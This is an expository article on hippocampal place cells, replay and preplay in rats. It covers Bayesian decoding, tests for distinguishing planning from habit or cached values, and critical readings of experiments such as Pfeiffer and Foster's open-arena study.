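# Hippocampal Replay, Preplay and Prefrontal Goal Coding as Evidence of Planning in Brains and Artificial Networks

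## Place cells, decoding and the definition of planning

Neuroscientists who study planning in animals work mostly with rats in mazes. A rat in a familiar maze may pause and then run straight to food it cannot see. It may have worked out the route during the pause, or done something much simpler, such as repeating a turn that led to food the day before. The run looks the same either way, and the rat cannot report what it did during the pause. So researchers look in the brain for activity that represents a future path or goal before the animal moves, and they disturb that activity to see whether the animal then chooses differently. More recently, researchers have begun to use much the same two methods to look for planning in artificial neural networks.

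Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested rats in an arena two metres square with 36 identical wells in the floor, any of which the experimenters could silently fill with chocolate milk from below. One well, called Home, stayed the same throughout a session but changed each day. After each drink at Home, the rat had to find milk in a randomly chosen well before Home provided milk again. The rats reached Home much faster than the random wells, although the shortest routes were equally long, so they evidently remembered where it was. For the first 19 trials of each day, the random wells never repeated, so every run Home was a new pairing of starting point and goal.

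This design makes it hard to explain the runs as blind repetition, but it does not by itself show planning, since a rat that steers by a landmark near Home needs no route in mind. The evidence needed to show that the rat planned depends partly on what researchers can decode from its brain activity and partly on what the word "planned" excludes.

### Place cells, theta, ripples and replay

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described Henry Molaison, a patient who had lost both hippocampi in surgery for epilepsy. He could still recall old memories but could not form new ones, as Ole Kiehn and Hans Forssberg recount in the Nobel Prize's *The Brain’s Navigational Place and Grid Cell System* (2014). Hippocampal damage also impairs navigation in rodents. Its effects include difficulty finding hidden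 goals and failure to recognise familiar surroundings, according to *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018).

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. The first report, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), was based on limited evidence. They recorded 76 units (signals they took to come from single neurons) in 23 rats on a platform of 24 by 36 centimetres, and eight fired preferentially when the rat was in a particular place and facing a particular direction. The clearest of the eight fired only when the rat faced certain ways on the platform while an experimenter held it by the shoulders. Switching off the lights stopped the response.

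O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested on this basis that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map. Activity for the animal's current position, together with a signal that it is moving or intends to move, would tend to activate the cells for the positions that come next, so the map would "anticipate" what the animal was about to sense. A rat without the map would be unable to learn to reach a place independently of any particular route, and would have to rely on rules such as "turn left at the junction". The idea that place cells help an animal find routes therefore dates from the discovery of the cells.

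Later recordings provided much stronger evidence for the map. Different cells have fields in different places, so together they cover an arena, and their fields rearrange in an unfamiliar room. Researchers have also found place-like cells in people by recording from epilepsy patients before surgery. O'Keefe shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in medicine with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who discovered grid cells. These neurons, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced points across an environment.

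Place cells behave differently depending on whether the animal is moving. While a rat walks or explores, the electrical field in its hippocampus oscillates roughly 6 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Jung and Kornmüller recorded it in rabbits in 1938, according to *Missing Puzzle Pieces in Dementia Research* (2024), and Green and Arduini studied it more fully in rabbits, cats and monkeys in 1954. Researchers have argued about its meaning ever since. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), a neuroscientist's retrospective, recalls that Endre Grastyán, who worked with cats, tied theta to the orienting response, while Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, insisted that it accompanies voluntary movement. In rats it also appears during REM sleep, as *A Neural Model of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hippocampal Theta Rhythms* (2021) notes. Within a single theta cycle,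 place cells can fire in a sequence, called a theta sweep, that runs from the animal's position to places ahead.

When the rat stops to eat or groom, or falls into slow-wave sleep, theta fades and sharp-wave ripples appear. These are brief bursts of fast, synchronous hippocampal activity. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel described them in 1978 as oscillations of 140 to 250 cycles a second, lasting 40 to 120 milliseconds, on top of a slower deflection. They begin in the hippocampal region CA3 and spread to neighbouring CA1, where O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had found their clearest cell. *On CA1 ripple oscillations in rats and the reassessment of asynchronicity evidence* (2025) treats the CA3 origin as widely accepted. *A consensus statement on detection of hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (2022) ranks ripples as the most synchronous activity pattern in the mammalian brain. Place cells fire intensely during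 ripples, even when the rat is asleep, which would be odd if they only signalled the animal's current location.

In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton showed that some of this firing repeats patterns from recent experience. They recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time while rats foraged on a platform and while they slept before and afterwards. Pairs of cells with overlapping fields, which had fired together during foraging, fired together again in the later sleep but not in the earlier sleep. The same group then showed that the pairs kept their relative timing, and Albert Lee and Wilson later found whole sequences in sleep that matched runs along a track. Replay is a time-compressed sequence of place-cell firing that traces a path through a known environment while the animal is still or asleep. An event typically takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, about twenty times faster than the run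 itself. Most replay coincides with ripples, but *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (2025) reports replay that occurs without them.

The sequences that Lee and Wilson found ran forward, in the order in which the rat had passed through the fields. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson reported reverse replay, in which the order runs backward, in rats that were awake and had paused to eat at the end of a track. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that the hippocampus cannot simply be repeating earlier activity in these events. On a narrow track many place cells respond to only one direction of travel, so the sequence of cells in a reverse event never occurs while the animal runs.

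Prospective replay is waking replay that traces a path the animal could take next, which makes it the obvious candidate for planning. Other waking replay events trace paths far from the animal or in a different enclosure. Researchers have to decode positions from spikes before they can tell these kinds of replay apart.

### How a decoder turns spikes into positions

Decoding means estimating from recorded activity what that activity represents. For place cells it takes two stages. While the rat runs, the experimenters measure how fast each cell fires at each position. Pfeiffer and Foster, for instance, divided their arena into bins of 2 centimetres and used only the periods when the rat moved faster than 5 centimetres a second. Then they take a short window of activity from a pause, count the spikes of each cell, and compute how probable each position is given those counts:

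P(x | n) ∝ P(x) × ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

Here x is a position, and n is the list of spike counts in the window, with nᵢ the count for cell i. The posterior, P(x | n), is the probability of position x given those counts. The prior, P(x), is the probability of x before taking the spikes into account. The average firing rate of cell i at x, in spikes per second, is fᵢ(x), and τ is the length of the window in seconds. The symbol ∏ᵢ means a product over all cells, and Σᵢ means a sum over them. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one computes the right-hand side for every position and divides each result by the total.

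The formula combines Bayes' rule with a simple model of firing. If cell i spikes at random at an average rate fᵢ(x), the probability of exactly nᵢ spikes in the window is given by the Poisson distribution, (τfᵢ(x))^nᵢ × exp(−τfᵢ(x)) / nᵢ!. Multiplying these probabilities across cells assumes that the cells fire independently at any given position. The factors τ^nᵢ and nᵢ! are the same at every position, so they cancel when comparing positions.

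In a simple example, three cells fire at 20, 5 and 1 spikes per second at place A, and at 1, 5 and 20 at place B. In a 20-millisecond window, the first cell fires once and the others stay silent. The product of the rates, each raised to the power of its cell's spike count, is 20¹ × 5⁰ × 1⁰ = 20 for A and 1¹ × 5⁰ × 20⁰ = 1 for B. The rates add up to 26 at both places, so the exponential term, exp(−0.02 × 26) or about 0.59, is the same for both and cancels. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 20/(20 + 1), or about 95%.

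Silence counts as evidence whenever the total firing rates differ between positions. If the third cell fired at only 1 spike per second at B, the total rate there would be 7 spikes per second, a quiet window would be a little more likely at B, and the posterior for A would drop to 93%. The prior matters more. If A had started with a probability of one in ten, the same spike would have raised it to only 69%. Pfeiffer and Foster gave every position the same prior so that the estimate would not be biased towards the rat's actual location or its favourite spots.

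One spike raised the estimate from 50% to 95%, and a stray spike would have raised it just as much, so these experiments need many cells. Pfeiffer and Foster kept only rats with at least 100 place cells recorded at once. To build a path from single estimates, they slid a 20-millisecond window along each burst of activity in 5-millisecond steps and joined the most probable positions. They accepted a sequence as a trajectory if it had at least ten steps, made no jump of 20 centimetres or more, and ended at least 40 centimetres from where it began.

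The decoder returns a position for any set of spikes, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the places on the map. Random firing therefore produces positions too, and sometimes a sequence of them that looks like a path, so researchers compare real events with shuffled ones. Decoding also applies firing rates measured during running to a rat that is sitting still, which assumes that a spike during a ripple stands for the same place as a spike during running. This assumption seems reasonable, and the smooth paths that result lend it some support. But even if the decoding were perfect, a researcher's ability to read a path from the hippocampus would not show that any other part of the rat's brain uses it.

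### Planning and the things that look like it

Planning is choosing what to do by using a model of the world to work out where possible actions lead, before acting. It produces a plan, which *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) defines as a proposed sequence of actions and states. The definition does not require the animal to be conscious or its plan to be correct.

Planning also does not require searching through the options one step at a time, as a chess program does. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, built a network whose connections encode which places are next to each other, and whose activity settles on a whole route at once. This counts as planning, but an experimenter who looked only for places represented one after another might miss it.

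A rat in a T-shaped maze can turn left for grain pellets or right for sugar water, which it likes about half as much. After some weeks, it runs up the stem and turns left nearly every time. At least five different processes would produce that turn.

The rat may plan, working out that left leads to pellets and right leads to sugar water, and choosing left because it prefers pellets. Or it may rely on cached values, which are stored estimates of how good each action is, learned from past outcomes and used without working out consequences. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, the estimate V for the left arm starts at 0, and each visit moves V a tenth of the way towards the value of what the rat received, so that V becomes V + 0.1 × (1 − V). After 20 visits, V is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If sugar water is worth 0.5, the same rule gives the right arm about 0.44 after 20 visits. The rat turns left because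 0.88 is larger than 0.44, without using any information about which reward is in each arm.

A habit is simpler still, because the sight of the junction triggers a left turn without any estimate of worth. Or the rat may recall the last run that ended well and repeat it. The remaining candidate is simple prediction of the next state. The left arm has followed the junction hundreds of times, so activity for the left arm may appear at the junction merely because that arm usually comes next, while a habit determines the turn. A decoder would then correctly detect the left arm in hippocampal activity just before the rat entered it, even though the rat had not planned.

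Outcome devaluation was designed to separate these processes, which more trials of the same kind cannot do. The experimenter devalues the pellets outside the maze, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness, and then returns the rat to the maze with no food in either arm. A planner should turn right at once, since left leads to something it no longer wants. The cached value of the left arm is still 0.88, because it changes only when the rat visits that arm. The arms are left empty so that the rat cannot learn the pellets' new value by tasting them there. But the rat also learns from finding the arms empty. Under the rule above, seven unrewarded visits lower the left arm's value to 0.42, below the right arm's, so the first few choices are the most informative.

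Devaluation leaves one alternative to planning, which is recall. A rat that remembers its last run and the pellets it found, and has no appetite for them now, will also turn right. A detour can distinguish recall from planning. Once the pellets are attractive again, the experimenter blocks the left arm and opens two passages that the rat has never used, one of which leads round to the pellets. The rat has no memories of using these passages and no cached values for them, but if it has a map of the place, it can still choose the one that leads to the pellets.

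| Process | Trained maze | Pellets devalued | Left arm blocked, new passages open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Left | Right at once | Takes the passage that leads round to the pellets |
| Cached values | Left | Left for the first several runs | No estimate for either passage |
| Habit | Left | Left | Runs to the barrier |
| Prediction of the next state | Left arm represented; something else chooses | Same | Same |
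| Recall of a past route | Left | Left, or right if the rat weighs the remembered food | No run to recall |

Edward Tolman, the American psychologist who introduced the term "cognitive map", used detour tests to argue against the behaviourists, who held that chains of sensory-motor responses could account for complex behaviour. According to Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Tolman's work showed that rats that had been exposed to a maze could infer shortcuts to a reward and find new routes when the old ones were blocked. These findings supported the idea that rats have a map of the maze. But a rat can also solve some detours by keeping track of its direction and distance from the start, or by heading for a landmark. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can run new routes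 to a fixed goal even without a functioning hippocampus. Success on a detour is therefore decent evidence against habit and cached values, but weaker evidence for planning, and it provides little evidence about whether the hippocampus was responsible.

Cached values and planning are also less distinct than the table suggests. An animal could store, for each place, how often it expects to visit every other place from there. It could then calculate a place's value by multiplying those expectations by what each place is worth today and adding the results. The stored expectations are called the successor representation, and Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) studied methods of this intermediate kind in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. In the T-maze, a rat using this method passes the devaluation test because it uses the pellets'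 current worth in each calculation. It fails the detour test because its stored expectations still reflect paths through the blocked arm.

Jensen and colleagues compared such methods in simulation. An agent with cached values did well only when the goal stayed in the same place across trials. An agent with the successor representation also coped with a goal that changed between trials. Both did poorly when the goal moved during a trial, while the network that inferred whole routes could intercept it. An experiment in which the food only moves from one day to the next therefore does not require planning in the strict sense.

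### From activity to planning, premise by premise

Behaviour alone, then, narrows the options without settling on one. Recordings are supposed to do better, and the argument from recordings to planning usually has four premises:

- The activity represents a future path.
- It occurs before the choice.
- It depends on the goal.
- The choice depends on it.

The conclusion that the animal planned does not quite follow, even if every premise is true. Suppose the rat recalls an old run to the pellets and then follows it. The activity represents the path ahead, occurs before the choice, would have been different for a different goal, and causes the choice, but the rat has only remembered the path. The argument also needs some evidence that the path came from a model of the maze. One of the six standards below adds this requirement, and the other five test the premises.

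1. *Decodable above chance.* This tests whether the activity represents a path at all. Since a decoder turns any spikes into positions, a path has to be better than those that shuffled data produce.

2. *Present before the action.* This tests the premise that the activity occurs before the choice, and tests it imperfectly, because experimenters can time a movement but not a decision. A rat may have made up its mind before it stopped, in which case the activity during the pause reflects a decision already taken.

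3. *Changes with the goal.* This tests the premise that the activity depends on the goal. The clean version moves the food and keeps the starting point the same. It has to rule out the influence of the past as well. Nalluru and colleagues describe "splitter cells", which fire on the stem of a T-maze at a rate that depends on the coming turn or on recent choices. If a rat must alternate between left and right, its last turn fixes its next one, and a cell that reflects the past will look as though it reflects the goal.

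4. *Covers untried paths.* This tests the word "future" in the premise that the activity represents a future path, and it also supplies the step that the argument lacked. On a well-worn track every path ahead is also a path behind. A route that the animal has never run cannot be a memory of running it. *Reasoning with programs in replay* (2025) cites one relevant finding: after animals had experienced two adjoining sections of a maze separately, replay joined them into a single path.

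5. *Predicts choice trial by trial.* This tests half of the premise that the choice depends on the activity, namely whether the two go together. Averages will not do. If a rat turns left on 70% of trials and its replay favours the left arm on 70% of trials, the two will agree on 58% of trials even if they have nothing to do with each other (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

6. *Changes choice when experimenters change its content.* This tests the other half, whether the activity helps to cause the choice. Hunger, or attention to one arm, could produce both the replay and the turn. The remedy is a content-specific intervention, a manipulation that changes which path or goal the activity represents and leaves the rest of the activity alone. Abolishing all ripples is a much blunter tool, because whatever else ripples do for memory goes with them.

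An animal could fail some of these criteria and still plan. The experimenter may have recorded too few cells or the wrong region, and a rat planning a familiar route would not represent an untried path. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success. Some successes also count for more than others. Researchers can test decodability and timing with most recordings, but an experiment that changes only the content of a replay is very hard to do.

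The premise that divides the field is that the choice depends on the activity. The 2022 consensus statement on ripples treats this as more or less settled, stating that in waking animals the internal generation of possible options contributes to the selection of a strategy. Van der Meer and Bendor (2025), in *Awake replay*, examined the rodent evidence closely and found only marginal support for a direct role in guiding behaviour. They prefer the view that waking replay supports learning for later use and marks memories for consolidation, the process that makes them last. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) presents evidence on both sides. In some tasks animals replay upcoming paths more, while in others replay seems decoupled from their preferences. The paper's own model leans towards a memory-based explanation. Mattar and Daw, in *Prioritized memory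 access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, combine planning and replay in one theory, in which the memories most useful for future decisions are accessed first.

The dispute also complicates the intervention test. Suppose a replay at noon adjusts the cached value of the left arm, and at one o'clock the rat turns left because of that value. Altering the noon replay would alter the turn, even though the rat didn't work anything out at one o'clock. To show that the rat planned during its pause, an experimenter has to intervene during the pause and change the next choice.

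## Replay of the path ahead before a rat moves

Most of the evidence linking replay to planning comes from recordings of prospective replay. The strongest is still from an experiment by Pfeiffer and Foster, in which rats alternated between searching for chocolate milk in random wells and returning to a Home well whose location changed each day.

### Sequences that end at the goal

Four rats did the task on two consecutive days while Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 hippocampal cells at once. Each day, Home was a well that had never been Home before, although the rats had occasionally found milk there.

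Each run Home started from the random well that the rat had just emptied, and for the first 19 trials of a day that well was always a new starting point. Any sequence from that well to Home during the pause therefore could not be a copy of an earlier trip between the two. The rat knew the ground in between, though, because it had foraged all over the arena.

Between 144 and 373 bursts of activity per session met the criteria for a trajectory. These events lasted 104 milliseconds on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. Pfeiffer and Foster compared each event with 5,000 shuffles that swapped the cells' identities and 5,000 that moved their place fields. All 2,028 events passed both tests at p < 0.02.

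Replay usually starts at the rat's own position, so events at Home represented Home, as expected. Events that occurred elsewhere, which Pfeiffer and Foster called away-events, are more informative. These ended at Home more often than at any other well. When Home moved on the second day, the bias moved with it, and Home was already over-represented during the first 19 trials.

Most of the analysis went into ruling out other explanations for this bias. Time spent at Home did not explain it, because although the rats spent a lot of time there, they spent even longer at some other wells that replay did not favour. The distribution of place fields did not explain it either. This had to be checked because, if more cells had place fields near Home, even haphazard firing would often decode to Home.

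Recent reward was not enough to attract replay to a place with no future use. Pfeiffer and Foster rotated and scaled the events that occurred at Home so that the previous random well always lay in the same spot. The events barely represented that well, even though the rat had just drunk milk there, and it was never the right place to go next.

The evidence also counts against the last explanation, that the hippocampus represents whatever is in front of the rat. During away-events, the rats did not tend to face Home or the path they were about to take, and the sequences matched the upcoming path better than the direction of the head.

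To compare replay with the rat's actual path, Pfeiffer and Foster drew rings around the rat every 2 centimetres, starting at a radius of 15 centimetres. On each ring, they measured the angle between the points where the decoded path and the actual path crossed it. The angles clustered around zero for the path the rat was about to take, but were much more spread out for the path by which it had arrived.

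When a rat did not go straight Home, the preceding sequences matched the path it took instead and represented Home more weakly than before runs to Home. A fixed bias towards Home, whatever its origin, would not vary with the rat's next move.

More recent work offers a simpler explanation for part of this result. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that once a rat stops, replay tends not to retrace the path the rat has just travelled. If so, replay would match the future path better than the past one even in a rat with no plan. The 2013 data hinted at this, since events at Home pointed away from the path just run. Pfeiffer and Foster suggested that this was because going back to the last random well was never correct. Avoiding the way back would not make sequences end at Home, so this explanation mainly weakens the comparison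 between future and past paths.

### Replay around barriers that moved

The arena had no obstacles, so a rat that knew the direction of Home did not have to work out a route. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, had rats find their way around barriers. Their arena was 90 centimetres square, with nine wells and twelve slots in the floor. Before each session they placed barriers in six of the slots, choosing a layout new to the rat from the 924 possible. The barriers were thin transparent rods, so the rat could see and smell through them. Home also moved each session, and some rats went through dozens of layouts. Three rats provided enough cells to decode replay.

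Widloski and Foster cut each replay into short steps. A step scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it ran across one. They then scored the same replays against the 923 other barrier layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the real layout scored above the 95th percentile of the others. By chance, this would happen in only one or two sessions. The fit appeared early in the session and did not depend on which way the rat was facing.

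The place fields changed much less. Widloski and Foster compared neighbouring sessions and found that 58% of the comparisons of individual cells met their test for stability, as did 87% of the comparisons of the whole population's activity at each location. The barriers still affected the timing of activity among the stable cells alone, so cells that kept their fields fired in a different order when the layout changed.

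This is the best evidence here that replay draws on the kind of map that planning requires. Sequences that go around a transparent barrier have to reflect which places the rat can reach from which, because activity that merely spread between cells whose fields lie close together would go straight through. A few replays did cross barriers, and Widloski and Foster showed in a simulation that leftover connections from earlier layouts could cause this.

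An up-to-date map is necessary for planning, but it has other uses. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes a simulation in which replay also adapts to new barriers. The programmers gave the simulation the barrier positions whenever the layout changed, and it generated replay from that stored layout. Replay can therefore avoid barriers without a search for a route to a goal. The rats in the barrier maze had also been running around the barriers all session, so replay of those recent runs would have avoided them too. Replay may also help to build the map. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* reports that, in recordings from a similar task with home and away wells, cells changed their spatial firing in the places where they had fired during replay.

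Widloski and Foster found that replays that began while a rat was drinking at a random well tended to end at Home, and that the rat was more likely to visit Home next if a replay had ended there. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* used the same maze.

### Results from simpler mazes

Mazes with only a few paths make it easier to tell which path a replay depicts, but their results are mixed. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* reports that Singer and colleagues (2013) tested rats on a two-choice maze and found that forward replay just before the decision depicted the correct path more often than the incorrect one once the rats chose correctly more than 85% of the time. In *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017) found that replay favoured the current trajectory just before departure and just after arrival, but not during long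 pauses. This task-related replay also predicted the accuracy of the rat's later decisions.

Whether replay favours the path ahead seems to depend on what the rat has to remember. Xu, Baracskay and colleagues (2019), in *Assembly responses of hippocampal CA1 place cells predict learned behavior*, recorded rats at the centre of an eight-arm maze. When the rats had to learn which arms held food, replay favoured the arm the rat would choose next. When they had to remember where they had already been, replay favoured the arm the rat had just left. Gillespie and colleagues, who also used an eight-arm maze, found no reliable link between replay and the next choice.

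Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019), in *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making*, followed six rats as they learned a task on a W-shaped track in a single day. From either side well, the rat had to return to the centre. From the centre, it had to remember which side it had last visited and go to the other. At the side wells, 43.7% of forward replays depicted the path the rat was about to take, while 26.7% depicted the alternative. This preference emerged as the rats learned the task.

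This difference is weak evidence of choice, because replay tends to start where the rat is. The alternative was the path to the centre from the opposite side well, which a rat at this well could not take without first crossing the maze. The rat made its real decision at the centre, where the figures were 37.9% for the chosen path and 31.6% for the other. That difference was not statistically significant, so hippocampal replay could not predict which way the rat would turn.

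Shin and colleagues also recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in choosing between options. The joint pattern of activity in the two regions was stronger when the hippocampus replayed the chosen path than when it replayed the alternative, including at the centre well. They suggest that the hippocampus replays the possible paths and the prefrontal cortex selects one. But the recordings would look much the same if the prefrontal cortex had already chosen a turn and responded more strongly to replay of the matching path.

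One experiment suggests that replay might predict a rat's choice only when the rat is changing its preference. Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, trained rats in a T-maze where one side gave sugar water for four seconds and the other for two. They then raised the smaller reward to eight seconds. The rats lost their old preference about a day before they adopted the new one. On the day before the new preference appeared, replay at the start of the maze matched the next choice on 65.7% of 70 trials. The match rate was 50.6% before the rewards changed and 53.1% after the rats had switched.

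These rats had no clear preference that day, so chance agreement should have been close to 50%. That makes the result more convincing than a match between two strong biases would be. It is less clear that the effect was confined to that day. The figures correspond to 46 of 70 trials during the changeover and 41 of 81 before it, and a standard test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.06. The pattern makes sense if rats plan when their old values have stopped working and otherwise act from habit, but it would also make sense if replay were updating those values.

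### How the recordings fare against the six standards

| Standard | Best evidence from these studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable above chance | All 2,028 events in the open arena passed two shuffle tests | None serious |
| Present before the action | Sequences occurred in the pause before the run | The rat may have decided earlier |
| Changes with the goal | The bias moved with Home and weakened before runs elsewhere | The rat's intention may have changed first |
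| Covers untried paths | New pairings of start and goal; new barrier layouts | Familiar ground; runs earlier in the session |
| Predicts choice trial by trial | Visits to Home were more likely after replay that ended there | No prediction at the centre of the W-track |
| Changes choice when its content is changed | None, since these studies only recorded replay during choice | No test of cause and effect |

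The first standard is the only one these studies meet without much dispute. The fourth is a closer call than it looks, because a map should allow new combinations of familiar stretches. A stricter test would be to open a passage the rat had never used and look for replay through it before the rat's first run there.

A more general problem is that something else may cause both the replay and the run. Replay would then come before the run, change with the goal and even predict the choice without influencing it. In the open arena, the correct destination after a random well was always Home, so a trained rat could have settled on Home before it finished drinking, or even before it found the milk. Hunger, attention or a clear memory of Home could also make a rat both replay the route and take it.

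An example with invented numbers shows how strong a correlation this could produce. Suppose that a rat has already decided to go Home in 80 of 100 pauses, and goes elsewhere after the other 20. A replay ends at Home in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, but has no influence on where the rat goes. The rat will then go Home after 48 of the 52 pauses with a replay that ends at Home (92%), and after 32 of the other 48 pauses (67%). An experimenter would find that replay predicts the choice, trial by trial, even though abolishing replay would not change the rat's choices.

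Better decoding would not remove this problem. It would only measure the correlation more precisely.

### Forming a plan or reporting one

The common-cause objection leaves open two accounts of prospective replay. In one, the rat has not yet settled on a route, and replay helps it choose. In the other, replay reflects a plan that already exists elsewhere in the brain. The rat may have planned in both cases, but replay contributed to the planning only in the first.

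Gao (2023), in *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, built a virtual rat that is a clear example of the first account. As it explores, connections strengthen between place cells for locations that are a short walk apart. When it stops, activity drifts through these connections along one possible path after another. Each replayed path excites simulated cells in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, and their activity rises as the path nears the goal. The rat then picks a direction with probability

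P(k) = exp(βVₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βVᵢ)

where Vₖ is the highest striatal activity during the replay of path k, the sum runs over all the paths replayed, and β sets how strongly the rat favours the best one. With β = 5 and two replayed paths that reach 0.9 and 0.4, the rat takes the better path 92% of the time. If the better path were never replayed, the rat could not choose it. In an animal whose replay only reports the plan, the same omission would make no difference.

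Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, tried to separate the two accounts using the recordings from the barrier maze. They first trained an artificial network that could either move or simulate a path. They could force the network to run a simulation and observe the effect. The network became more likely to take the first step of a simulated path if that path reached the goal, and less likely if it missed.

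The rats' next move also agreed with the first step of a replay more often if that replay reached Home without crossing a wall. But Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar point out that the replay could have changed the rat's tendencies, or the rat could already have been inclined to take a good route. They therefore looked at pauses with at least three replays. If each replay improves the plan, later ones should reach the goal more often, even though the rat has not moved.

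After the analysis allowed for the passage of time, the third replay favoured Home more than the first did (p = 0.009), while the evidence for the second was weaker (p = 0.068). No such increase appeared when the rat did not know where the next reward would be. This is some of the better evidence that replay forms the plan, but it isn't decisive. A rat might stop replaying once it has found a good route, which would affect which sequences of three replays enter the analysis. The required delay of 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A decision could also become firmer elsewhere in the brain during the pause, and successive replays would then increasingly reflect it.

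A better experiment could control when the rat can decide, by letting it stop and only then signalling which of two goals holds food. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex could show whether signs of a choice appear there before or after the first replay of the chosen route. If they reliably appear before it, replay probably reflects a choice already made. If they appear after it, and shift towards good routes and away from replayed dead ends, replay is more likely to be forming the choice. The order would still not prove causation, because a slower process could drive both the replay and the prefrontal activity.

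To test whether replay forms the plan or only reflects it, an experimenter must alter the content of the replay after the signal and before the run, for example by making it depict the other route. If replay forms the plan, the rat's next choice should shift towards that route when it looks good and away from it when it leads to a dead end. The rat should take the route it was already going to take if replay only reflects the plan.

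## Preplay, or sequences that come before the experience

The rats in the open arena and the barrier maze already knew those environments, so their replay could have come from earlier runs. Preplay is a firing sequence that matches the order in which place cells will later fire on a path the animal has not yet travelled, so it would be harder to explain this way.

The definition covers two very different situations. An animal may produce the sequence in sleep before it has ever seen the track, or it may have already seen part of a maze, with food in it, from behind a barrier. Some authors also use "preplay" for any sequence that comes before a run, even on a track the animal knows well. *Spontaneous Neural Dynamics and Multi-scale Network Organization*, for instance, uses it for the familiar firing order of a learned run when that order occurs before the animal sets off.

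On a familiar track, a sequence that comes before the run is just prospective replay, and calling it preplay causes confusion. Prospective replay can depend on the animal's goal, but it may draw on memories of the route. Preplay of an unseen track cannot draw on such memories, and it cannot depend on a goal there because the animal does not know of one. Using one word for both may lead readers to conclude that animals work out routes to goals in places they have never seen, which neither kind of result shows.

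### Sequences for a track the animal has never seen

Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010), in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, recorded between 10 and 26 hippocampal neurons in each of four mice that had never been on a linear track. The mice slept or rested in a high-walled box, from which they could not see the track, and then ran on it. Dragoi and Tonegawa compared the order in which the place cells fired along the track with their order in earlier brief events in which at least four of the cells fired. The order matched, forwards or in reverse, in 16.1% of these events.

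In a related test, mice that knew one straight track rested at its ends while a barrier closed off a new arm. Of the events that involved at least four of the cells that later fired on the new arm, 14.2% matched the cells' order on that arm, compared with about 3% by chance. Most of the matching events did not look like replay of the familiar track, since 54 of 75 had no significant correlation with the cells' order on that track.

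Dragoi and Tonegawa (2013) then reported that, in rats, different sets of firing sequences during sleep or rest each matched a different new track. They proposed that the hippocampus has a large stock of sequences and partly selects from these for a new track. This could help explain why replay can appear after only one or two laps of a new track, which seems too soon for all the necessary connections to have formed from scratch.

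### How researchers test a sequence against chance

Suppose that five place cells, A to E, have their fields in that order along a track. In the sleep before the first run, each fires once, in the order A, C, B, D, E. The rank-order correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of cells, and d is the difference between a cell's rank on the track and its rank in the event. The ranks of B and C each differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. ρ ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a perfect reversal.

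To find out how often chance would match the order this well, researchers can shuffle the cells' identities, which here means trying every order of the five cells. Five of the 120 orders reach at least 0.9: the perfect order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. Chance therefore produces a match this good 4.2% of the time. Dragoi and Tonegawa set their threshold at 2.5%, which only the perfect order would meet, so this event would fail.

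An event also has more than one chance to match, because reverse sequences count and the cells often have a different order for each direction of travel. With four different orders available, five cells firing in random order would match one perfectly 3.3% of the time. A single event is therefore weak evidence, so researchers compare the share of real events that pass with the share of shuffled events that do, much as they use control tests for probes in artificial networks.

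The result depends on what the researchers shuffle. Place cells often fire several spikes in quick succession. Suppose that only cells A and B fire, three times each, and all of A's spikes come first. A had a one in two chance of going first. But if the researchers shuffle the six spikes separately, all of A's spikes come first in only one of 20 arrangements, so an unremarkable event looks significant.

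Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, measured this effect in recordings from five rats. About 5% of randomised events passed as replay when they used one spike per cell, and about 17% did when they used every spike. Dragoi and Tonegawa also used every spike, but they shuffled whole cells, which keeps each cell's spikes together, so the 17% rate can't be applied directly to their events.

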